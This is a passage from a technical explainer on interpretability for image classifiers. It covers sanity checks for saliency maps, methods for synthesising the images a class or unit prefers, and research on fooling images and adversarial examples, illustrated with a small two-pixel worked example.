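The result of a randomisation test depends on the measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used several, including rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did, although the paper concludes overall that Grad-CAM passes and guided backpropagation fails. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but it stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions.

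Smooth maps are especially likely to have a high cosine similarity even when they rank positions differently. For example, (5, 6, 5) and (6, 5, 6) rank their positions in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.985. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which presents a vision transformer with a built-in heatmap, reports a case where the heatmap after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original but a negative rank correlation. The overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

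Methods that need only forward passes can also appear to fail. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tested LIME and KernelSHAP, which divide a photograph into irregular pieces called superpixels and estimate each one's effect by hiding different combinations. After the weights of VGG-16 were randomised, the new maps had a low rank correlation with the originals, but a measure based on edge directions gave a similarity of about 0.86. The program draws the superpixels from the photograph, so their outlines stay the same when the weights change.

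The result of a randomisation test also depends on which layers the researcher randomises. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) replaces the weights of only the last three layers of VGG-16. Nie and colleagues' experiments suggest that guided backpropagation's map would change little in such a test, because it depends mainly on the convolutional layers. That would show that the map is insensitive to the final layers, but not that it ignores training altogether. *Hidden Monotonicity* treats the test as only a complementary diagnostic and cites the objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022).

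Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. If a picture contains only a digit, a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map for a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else in the picture. The two maps would then look alike even if the method worked perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet photographs have a similar problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

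They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random network would not single out:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect whether it was missing.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
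- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of them determined the label, and its position was random. The network reached about 77% accuracy.

On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. On the tasks with two objects, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient, and that the test may be too weak to rank methods.

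They support this with example maps judged by eye, so it is unclear how often the maps are right. In the BlockMNIST experiment by Shah and colleagues, the plain gradient highlighted a block that carried no information, which is a reason for caution. Still, a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the network's weights.

Yona and Greenfeld's results don't refute the explanation by Nie and colleagues, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, while Nie and colleagues compared different classes within one network. A network trained to ignore baboons may learn convolutional filters that respond weakly to them, and guided backpropagation would then leave the baboon out. In a network that has learned to recognise both objects, guided backpropagation could still give nearly the same picture for every class. The comparison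 between classes is more relevant to a question such as "why a cat and not a dog?", and guided backpropagation does badly on it.

Passing the tests is also weak evidence for a method. Sarpong and Commey describe them as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with a network's weights and draw the resulting noise as a heatmap. Any change to the weights would change the heatmap completely, but the heatmap would not show which pixels mattered.

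## Class visualisation: synthesising the image a class or unit prefers

Class visualisation starts from a blank or random image and changes its pixels step by step to raise a class score. It doesn't need a photograph, whereas saliency maps and Grad-CAM explain one photograph at a time. The same procedure applied to an inner unit is called feature visualisation, and the general technique is activation maximisation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, notes that there are so many possible images that a collection may lack the ones that would reveal what a unit responds to. It gives this as a reason to synthesise images instead of searching a collection for maximally activating patches.

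*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the technique for networks trained without labels, where nobody knows in advance which neuron, if any, represents a class. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to an AlexNet-like network trained with ImageNet labels, so they could pick the output for the class they wanted to see.

### The objective and the loop

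Simonyan and colleagues look for the image that maximises

S_c(x) − λ(x_1² + … + x_n²),

where S_c is the class score and the sum runs over all pixel values. The second term, an L2 penalty, discourages extreme pixel values, and λ sets its strength. The search is called gradient ascent:

1. Choose a starting image x.
2. Run it forward to get the class score, then backward to get the input gradient.
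3. Replace x with x + η(∂S_c/∂x − 2λx), where η is a small step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score stops rising or a fixed number of steps is over.

Simonyan and colleagues started with an image whose values were all zero. They subtracted the average training image from their network's inputs, so zero stood for that average, and they added it back at the end.

Suppose we run this on the two-pixel network with λ = 1 and no limits on the pixel values. At image A = (0.9, 0.8) the gradient of the score is (4, 2), and the penalty subtracts (1.8, 1.6). With η = 0.1, the first step leads to (1.12, 0.84), so the left pixel is already brighter than white. The ascent slows down as the penalty grows, and it settles where the two balance, at (2, 1). Other starting images lead elsewhere:

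| Start | Neurons active at the start | End of the ascent | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.9, 0.8) | h1 and h2 | (2, 1) | 7 |
| B = (0.6, 0.9) | h1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 6 |
| (0.1, 0) | h2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | none | (0, 0) | 0 |

No image with pixels between 0 and 1 scores more than 3, so the first two results are far from any input the network would normally receive. The results also depend on the starting image, because the ascent follows only the local slope. From (0.1, 0), the ascent never activates h1, which contributes most of the score for image A. From (0.2, 0.5), the score has no slope, so the penalty turns the image black.

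The third result still helps show what h2 detects. The top images in a collection left this unclear, but the pixels in the synthesised image have equal and opposite values, which suggests that h2 detects the difference between them.

Raising λ can keep the pixels in range. With λ = 2, the ascent from image A ends at (1, 0.5), but this image scores 2.0, less than image A's 2.2. If the program instead clips pixel values to between 0 and 1 and keeps λ = 1, the ascent ends at (1, 1), which scores 3. In that image h2 is zero, so the class visualisation lacks one of the two features that the class score uses.

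### Score or probability

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score because, as noted earlier, a program can raise the softmax probability merely by lowering the other scores. The gradient of the probability contains a term for every class:

∂P_c/∂x = P_c(∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x).

Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability, but the resulting images were less visually prominent. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) make the same choice for the same reason.

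The score also has a weakness, because a network's predictions don't determine its class visualisations, as Srinivas and Fleuret's argument about saliency maps implies. In the earlier two-class example, adding −4x1 + 5x2 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged, but the ascent from image A then ends at (−0.5, 4) instead of (2, 1).

### Suppressing noise

Gradient ascent on a real network with only an L2 penalty, or none, often produces noisy images that people cannot recognise. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, the input gradient often has large components at high frequencies, which are patterns that alternate between light and dark over very few pixels. Natural photographs consist mostly of lower frequencies.

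Blurring the image slightly between steps removes such patterns by averaging neighbouring pixels. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined blurring with several other regularisers, including clipping, which sets pixels to zero if their values are small or they contribute little to the activation. The paper reports that the combination produced clearer pictures. Another option is a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Both blurring and this penalty also weaken real edges, which a unit may respond to.

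With random transformations, the program shifts the image by a few pixels, rotates it slightly or resizes it before each step, so the image has to excite the unit on average over all these versions. A pattern of alternating light and dark columns turns into its opposite when it moves by one pixel, so its effects on the unit tend to cancel, while a broad shape hardly changes. Randomness can also free an ascent that is stuck. In the two-pixel network, the ascent from image B approaches (1.5, 1.5) and stops there, although it could continue to (2, 1) if the left pixel were slightly brighter. If the program adds a little random noise before each step, the left pixel is brighter in half the copies. The average gradient after the penalty is (0.5, −0.5), which points towards (2, 1).

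*Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) concluded that the remaining defects often came from the optimisation and that standard techniques could fix them. Its main technique was to represent the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, using the Fourier transform. Gradient ascent then adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, with the low frequencies scaled up.

With two pixels there are only two waves, the average brightness a and half the difference b, so that x1 = a + b and x2 = a − b. At image A, the score's derivative is 6 with respect to a and 2 with respect to b. If b is written as 0.1c and the ascent adjusts c, the derivative with respect to c is 0.2, and each change in c changes b by a tenth as much. The difference between the pixels therefore grows a hundred times more slowly than if the ascent adjusted b directly. If increasing the difference raises the score at every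 step, the difference will still appear in the end. This is the advantage over blurring, which removes fine detail whether or not that detail raises the score.

Simple regularisers are still used. Flovik, for example, used an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualise the features that a sparse autoencoder had found in ResNet-18.

Zhu and Cangelosi used the Fourier technique with 1,000 steps per image on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four models produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and clustered yellow-green shapes for "pineapple". In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, the early layers produced edges and fine textures, the middle layers honeycombs and grids, and the later layers fur and eyes. Zeiler and Fergus found the same progression using patches of real images. Both studies relied on visual inspection to describe these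 patterns.

MobileNet's pictures often contained many copies of the same insect, which Zhu and Cangelosi interpret as a sign that it relies heavily on local features. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, regard such repetition as an artefact of activation maximisation. Both readings may be partly right. If a network averages each channel over all positions before computing the class scores, another ladybird raises the "ladybug" score. But photographs seldom contain twenty ladybirds, so the picture exaggerates an effect that matters little in practice.

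### Borrowing from real images

The methods in this section so far use only general assumptions about images, such as smoothness, and they become less effective as networks get deeper. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Olah's method needed about a dozen kinds of random transformation for VGG, and that no number was enough for modern architectures. On a vision transformer, the method produced pictures with far more high-frequency content than photographs have. Researchers have therefore taken more and more information from real images.

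In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues proposed using a generator network. A generator G learns from many photographs to turn a short list of numbers z into a realistic image, and gradient ascent changes z to raise the unit's activation on G(z). The results look much more realistic, but they can only contain what the generator can produce. Suppose a generator for the two-pixel network had been trained only on uniform images and always made both pixels equal. Neuron h2 would be zero for every image it produced, so optimising z could not show what h2 responds to.

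MACO, by Fel and colleagues, synthesises images without a learned generator. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their averages over a collection of photographs and optimises only the phases, which people mainly rely on to recognise objects. The only random transformations it needs are cropping and added noise.

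With two pixels, a phase is a plus or minus sign. Suppose the collection consists of images A and B. Their pixel sums are 1.7 and 1.5, which average 1.6, and their pixel differences are 0.1 and 0.3 in size, which average 0.2. MACO is then limited to four images, namely (0.9, 0.7), (0.7, 0.9) and their negatives. The first has the highest score, 2.0. It looks far more like an ordinary image than (2, 1) does, but the sizes of its sum and difference came from the collection. The network determined only that the image should be bright and that the left pixel should be brighter.

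Fel and colleagues tested their images on six other networks. When the images were made from a residual network, ResNetV2, the other networks classified 82% to 97% of MACO's images as the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% of those made with Olah's method.

Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, matches the distribution of activations in several layers to that of reference images, instead of maximising an activation. For a class, the reference images are random training photographs of it, and for an inner unit they are the patches that activate it most. Suppose a channel has activations of (3, 5, 4, 6) at four positions in the synthesised image and (0, 8, 1, 0) in a real one. Sorted, the real values are 0, 0, 1 and 8. VITAL's target for each synthetic activation is the real value of the same rank, so the targets are (0, 1, 0, 8). Ordinary activation maximisation would raise all four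 activations, but VITAL's loss raises one and lowers the others, which discourages repeated copies of a feature.

For an inner unit, the reference patches may also activate channels that have nothing to do with it. A unit for birds' beaks may often be active together with channels for grass. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit, computed by a backward pass, before it compares the distributions. On ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues obtained these results for class visualisations:

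| Method | ResNet50 predicts the intended class | CLIP predicts the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Olah's Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion, which also matches feature statistics | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

Although the method maximises a class score, it often fails to make that class the network's top prediction. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features in the images that mislead the network. A high score for one class doesn't prevent another from scoring higher, which is the disadvantage of optimising scores instead of probabilities. MACO's figures here are also much worse than those in the paper that introduced it, but the networks, image sizes and tests differ, so neither set should be taken as a general measure of its quality.

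CLIP's predictions show that VITAL's pictures resemble the class, but not that ResNet50 uses the features in them. VITAL copies statistics from photographs of the class, and some of those statistics may have no influence on the class score. For inner units, VITAL uses reference patches, so if someone had replaced a channel's top images, as Nanfack and colleagues did, VITAL would presumably reproduce the replacements.

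The newest methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with noise and gradually removing it. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, so that the image activates the chosen unit. The images look realistic, but a prompt can only steer the generator towards things that words describe well.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid prompts and define the goal as a distribution of images:

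q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is the unit's activation and β sets how strongly the activation counts. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from natural images. If images A and B are equally common and s is the class score, then with β = 1 the share of A rises from 50% to 67%, because exp(2.2) is about twice exp(1.5). In practice a diffusion model stands in for p, and at each denoising step the program adds a small push along the gradient of the activation.

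*A Distributional View* tested this on 100 features of a convolutional version of DINOv3. At similar activation levels, its pictures scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for a method that uses prompts. However, an attractive picture can score well on QualiCLIP without being faithful to the feature.

Researchers have also begun to visualise features in diffusion models. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses gradient ascent, starting from an image already steered towards the feature being visualised. Starting this way makes the search easier, but the starting image can also determine the result, as it did in the two-pixel network.

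### How much of the picture comes from the prior

Every regulariser is a prior, an assumption about which images are likely before taking the network's output into account. Zhou and colleagues make this explicit. Maximising s(x) − λR(x), where R is any penalty, is the same as finding the single most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x)) exp(−λR(x)), in which the second factor is the prior. For the L2 penalty, this prior is a separate bell curve for every pixel value, so an image drawn from it is random noise. This helps explain why an L2 penalty alone does so little to prevent noisy images.

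A stronger prior makes the picture more natural but gives the network less influence over what the picture contains. Fel and colleagues measured this trade-off on a vision transformer. Without its two random transformations, MACO reached a higher class score (11.7 instead of 5.05), but its pictures were further from real images of the class (707 instead of 618 on a measure of distance in the network's own features).

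Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both object to learned generators because nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the generator and which from the network under study. The objection also applies to their own methods, though less to MACO, which takes only one average magnitude per frequency from real images, than to VITAL, which takes much more. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a prior based on whole photographs will add a boat whether or not the network responds to it, and the picture will hide the problem the researcher was looking for. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing such shortcuts may require images that depart from natural statistics, and Zhou and colleagues admit that a natural-image prior may miss evidence the network uses but photographs lack.

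Researchers can check a visualisation by repeating it for the same unit with several priors. A property that appears with both weak and strong priors is more likely to come from the network than one that appears only with a strong prior. Fel and colleagues also note that adversarially trained networks produce fewer high-frequency patterns even without regularisers, just as they gave clearer saliency maps, but a researcher who uses such a network is no longer studying the original one.

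The same loop can also show what a layer keeps of a particular photograph. Feature inversion, which Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, searches for an image whose feature vector matches the photograph's, so the target is a list of activations instead of one high number. For image B the target is (0.5, 0). Every image whose pixels add up to 1.5 and whose left pixel is no brighter than its right matches it exactly, and a very small L2 penalty selects (0.75, 0.75). The hidden layer has preserved the total brightness but not the contrast between the pixels. Here too the prior fills in whatever the network discarded, so a sharp detail in an inverted image does not prove that the layer contains it.

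### Networks altered to show any picture

A visualisation may be misleading even if the optimisation works perfectly. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit behaves on relevant data. They built two kinds of network in which this is possible.

The first contains what they call a fooling circuit. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues add a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. This is an easy distinction, because a visualisation starts as noise and never looks like a photograph on the way. With a large constant k, the circuit in effect computes

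B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C.

These letters name units, not the two standard images. If D = 2, F = 7 and k = 100, a photograph gives B = 0 and C = 7, so A copies the feather unit. A synthetic image gives B = 2 and C = 0, so A copies the doughnut unit, and the gradient reaches only D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to shuffle the visualisations of the whole last layer of InceptionV1. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier E made a few mistakes. A small change to the circuit let them make the visualisations show any pattern they liked, including the Mona Lisa.

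The second kind needs no classifier. It works because synthesised images usually produce much higher activations than photographs. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a layer of ResNet-50 with biases so negative that they output zero for every training image. During gradient ascent, activations rose high enough to switch these units on, and the units then determined the visualisation. All 512 units of the layer had nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy did not change.

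The two-pixel network can be altered in the same way. Adding a neuron h3 = ReLU(x1 + 10x2 − 11) changes the score to 3 h1 + h2 + h3. For pixels between 0 and 1, the sum inside h3 is never above zero, so no ordinary image gets a different score. But the ascent from image A activates h3 on its way to (2, 1), changes course, and ends at (2, 6.5), as if the class preferred a bright right pixel. Limiting pixel values to at most 1 would prevent this. In a real network, however, even pixels within the valid range can form patterns that occur in no photograph, so a unit that is silent on all photographs could still alter the ascent.

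These alterations require control over the network, so they matter mainly for audits. Nanfack and colleagues' attack instead changed the top photographs and barely affected the synthesised images. Using both methods would expose either attack, but might not expose one designed against both.

### Do ordinary networks process these pictures normally?

To find out whether unaltered networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared how InceptionV1 processes photographs and visualisations of the same class. They computed the rank correlation between two images' activations in each layer, then rescaled it so that 1 is the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for photographs of different classes. If a cat visualisation activates much the same units as a cat photograph, the rescaled correlation between them should be near 1.

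The values were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the network's response to a cat photograph was about as similar to its response to a cat visualisation as to its response to a pizza photograph. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

The measurement better supports a narrower conclusion. A visualisation has odd colours, many copies of its subject and no ordinary background. Each of these could lower a correlation over all the activations in a layer, even if the few units that matter for "cat" responded normally. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but they expected agreement in the middle layers, which other researchers have linked to complex patterns and object parts. In many of those layers they did not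 find it. They tested Olah's method on the last layer of one network. A method such as VITAL, which copies activation statistics from photographs, would probably do better on this check, but partly because it optimises something close to what the check measures.

The third part of *Don't trust your eyes* examines theoretically what someone could predict about a unit from its visualisation, defined as the images with the highest and lowest activations together with those two values. The unit's activation for any other image must lie between the two values, so guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. The same holds for functions known to be convex or to increase with every pixel value.

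Visualisations are not enough to predict the output of even a linear function of two pixels. The functions 0.9x1 + 0.1x2 and 0.1x1 + 0.9x2 are both lowest, at 0, for a black image and highest, at 1, for a white one, so their visualisations are identical. For the image (1, 0), however, their values are 0.9 and 0.1. Among the classes of function that Geirhos and colleagues examined, only constant functions and linear functions of a single input could be predicted exactly from their visualisations.

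The theorem concerns exact maxima and minima, while real visualisations use regularisers, which can make a difference. With an L2 penalty and λ = 1, the ascent on those two linear functions ends at (0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45), which reveals their weights. But a penalty is not a general solution for networks with ReLUs, since the altered two-pixel network gave a misleading picture with the same penalty. The theorem also sets a high standard, a guarantee that covers every input and every network of a given type. A picture that doesn't meet this standard could still suggest a correct hypothesis about a particular unit.

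Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always together with real images. They see two ways forward, either abandoning activation maximisation or building networks whose structure makes visualisations more trustworthy. VITAL and the diffusion method of Zhou and colleagues abandon activation maximisation but rely on a stronger prior.

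Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, cite the criticism but still use visualisation to check other tools. They study linear classifiers that detect concepts such as "horse" in a layer of ResNet50. Researchers often assume that an accurate classifier has found the network's direction for the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a second set of classifiers with no examples of the concept, using images that the first set had wrongly accepted. The second set averaged 74% accuracy over 148 concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers, so much of the ordinary classifiers' accuracy may come from things that merely accompany the concept. Accuracy alone would not reveal this, but a visualisation of the direction may reveal it by showing a fence or a field instead of a horse. The researcher can then test that suspicion on photographs.

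## Fooling images: high confidence without a recognisable object

A fooling image is one that people cannot recognise but that a network assigns to a class with high confidence, meaning a high softmax probability. Gradient ascent readily produces such images when it is run without the regularisers that make class visualisations recognisable. An adversarial example, by contrast, shows an object that people still recognise. It is a real image changed so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network assigns it to the wrong class.

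### The smallest change that alters the label

Szegedy and colleagues treated the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the change r that

minimises |r|, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r lying between 0 and 1,

where f gives the network's label and |r| is the length of r. An exact solution is usually out of reach. They therefore minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is high when the network gives l a low probability, and searched for a suitable value of c.

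In the two-pixel network from the saliency example, the rival class always scores 1.2. Image A = (0.9, 0.8) scores 2.2, so r must lower the score by slightly more than 1 to change the label. The gradient is (4, 2), so the score falls fastest in the direction (−2, −1). The change (−0.2, −0.1) leads to (0.7, 0.7), where both classes score 1.2, and any small further step in that direction changes the label.

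With two pixels this change is plainly visible, but a far smaller one was enough to change AlexNet's label. Across 64 images, the typical change per pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Szegedy and colleagues display altered versions of photographs they picked at random, and AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich".

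The direction of the change matters much more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some of these changes also fooled other networks. Examples made for one digit network fooled a smaller, separately trained one 20.3% of the time, while somewhat larger random noise never did.

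### Three ways to make a fooling image

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced fooling images for a copy of AlexNet and for LeNet, a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. They had hoped the images would be recognisable. Two of their three procedures use an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Keep the best image found so far for each class.
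2. Pick one of these images and alter it at random.
3. Run the altered image forward. If its probability for any class beats that of the current best image, it takes that image's place.
4. Repeat for thousands of generations.

One procedure, direct encoding, changes each pixel value independently, starting from random noise. The other changes a small program, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Putting the horizontal position through a bell curve, for example, makes the picture symmetrical, and a sine wave makes it repeat. Random changes to the program therefore alter whole patterns at once. People using the website Picbreeder had already bred recognisable pictures with this encoding, so it does not rule out recognisable results.

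The third procedure is gradient ascent on the class probability, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise.

| Procedure | Backward pass? | Confidence on ImageNet classes | Confidence on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, direct encoding | No | Median 21.59% after 20,000 generations | Median 99.99% after 200 generations |
| Evolution, CPPN encoding | No | Median 88.11% after 5,000 generations | Median 99.99% after 200 generations |
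| Gradient ascent | Yes | 99.99% for the classes shown | – |

Only gradient ascent needs access to the weights. The evolutionary searches need just the output probabilities.

The AlexNet copy's median confidence was 60.3% on real validation images and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. A typical CPPN image got about the same confidence as a correctly classified photograph. Direct encoding failed for most ImageNet classes, but for 45 classes it produced static-like images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence.

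Evolution was also less successful with cats and dogs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned these animals better because ImageNet has many photographs of them. They also suggest that having many similar breeds holds down the softmax probability, because an image that raises the score for one spaniel tends to raise the scores for the others.

### What the images reveal about learned features

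Many of the CPPN images make some sense once one knows the label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Images for the digit 1 tend to contain vertical bars. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an image needs only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not all the features of a typical member. Separate runs found different images for the same class, so several different sets of features seem to be enough for one class.

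Many images also repeat one element. CPPNs tend to produce repetition anyway, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand to test whether they affected confidence. In many images the confidence fell, though only a little. They infer that networks learn small and medium-sized features better than the overall structure of an object, since a photograph rarely shows a dozen pairs of fox ears. The small drops support the weaker claim that global structure affects how networks classify images less than it affects how people do, but they don't show that it has no effect on networks.

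Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, object that the elaborate patterns come from the search procedure. They fed pure random noise into a digit network, which gave some class a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, exceeded the same threshold on 93.4%. That network labelled none of the noise "airplane", but a single gradient step from noise towards a chosen class produced that class 75.3% of the time on average.

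This shows that a network can be confident without any visible pattern. The starfish colours are still relevant, because the encoding can produce any colours and the search selected these using the network's output. But Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained on ImageNet may be harder to fool, and the poor results of direct encoding suggest that they are. As with class visualisation, the image reflects both the network and the prior in the search.

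### Other networks and retraining

Some fooling images also work on networks other than the one they were evolved for, so they exploit more than the accidents of one training run. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For ImageNet, 64.4% of the images evolved on one network got the same top label from the other, but only 6.1% got at least 99% confidence from both. Between different designs, 20.7% of images evolved for GoogLeNet got the same top label from AlexNet, and 17.3% did in the other direction. Agreement by chance would be very rare with 1,000 classes, so the networks share some of the features involved, but the images also contain much that is specific to one network.

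Averaging the outputs of several networks did not prevent fooling. Images evolved against three networks at once reached at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, although two of the three had nearly the same design.

One possible remedy is to add a class for fooling images and retrain the network. For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues gave this class 9,000 CPPN images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class. When they evolved new images to fool the retrained network, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For digits, they repeated the cycle to produce 15 networks, each trained on images that had fooled the earlier ones. The median fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but was back at 99.15% for the last.

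The ImageNet result may be due more to the images' style than to their lack of a recognisable object. The retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the fooling class, so it had learned to detect CPPN images in general. A different kind of fooling image might still have deceived it.

### Why high confidence is so easy to reach

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fooling images get high confidence because a classifier learns only the probability of each class given an image. Softmax makes these probabilities add up to 1 even for static. Training fixes the boundaries between classes where there are photographs, but the boundaries extend through the whole space of possible images. Most of the region for "lion" may therefore lie far from any lion photograph, and an image deep inside it can get higher confidence than a real lion near a boundary. A model that also learned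 how probable each image is could reject fooling images. Later work found that generative models can also assign high density to images unlike their training data, which makes this solution less promising.

Goodfellow and colleagues give a more specific explanation, based on adding up many tiny effects. Suppose a score is a weighted sum w · x, and η is a change to the image. Then

w · (x + η) = w · x + (w_1 η_1 + w_2 η_2 + … + w_n η_n).

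If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the sum Σ w_i η_i is largest when each η_i is +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. Each term is then ε|w_i|, and the total is εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of input values. AlexNet has n = 150,528. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, a single brightness level, the score rises by 5.9. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the terms would cancel, and the typical effect would be about 0.015 for weights of equal size.

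For a deep network, the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the training loss in place of the weights and changes every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. It needs only one backward pass. For image A, it lowers both pixels by ε and the score by 6ε, so ε = 0.17 is enough to change the label. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

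The same reasoning applies to fooling images, because a linear score keeps growing as the image moves away from the training data. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near stored points, were not fooled by random noise, but they generalise poorly.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear around an image. It computed exactly where a ReLU network's slope changes along a line, and found that the path to an adversarial example crosses many linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction. The network is therefore not strictly linear along that path. A weaker version of the assumption could still hold, since a score can rise steadily across many pieces if their slopes point in roughly the same direction.

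Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that multiplying an image by an ever larger factor α makes a ReLU network's highest class probability approach 1. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each. The scaled image eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there on the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to α. The theorem holds for almost every starting image, provided that no two classes have the same gradient in a region.

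In the two-pixel network, image A multiplied by α scores 5.2α − 3, against 1.2 for the rival class. The probability is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.998 at α = 2 and 0.99999 at α = 3. But the last two images have pixels brighter than white. Clipping either one to the valid range gives (1, 1), which has a probability of only 0.86.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. They therefore scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. A CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. However, the median scaling factor was 8.1, which puts roughly seven in eight pixel values at the maximum. The experiment therefore mostly shows overconfidence on nearly white images, a real fault but not quite the one the theorem describes.

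They also tried two kinds of training on noise. In the simpler kind, the network learns to give all classes equal probability on noise images. In the other, a program first alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, and the network learns from the altered version. The table gives the average confidence in the top class for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on altered noise |
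|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training on plain noise did not protect the network against optimised noise, much as Nguyen and colleagues' retraining had failed on digits. Training on altered noise worked without reducing accuracy on the original task. Both kinds of training also made the network much less confident about house numbers, but made almost no difference for CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues found it harder to lower confidence on images that resemble the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) returns to the idea of an extra class and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the training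 data. That guarantee may not cover ordinary fooling images, because their pixel values are within the valid range.

### Defects or real features?

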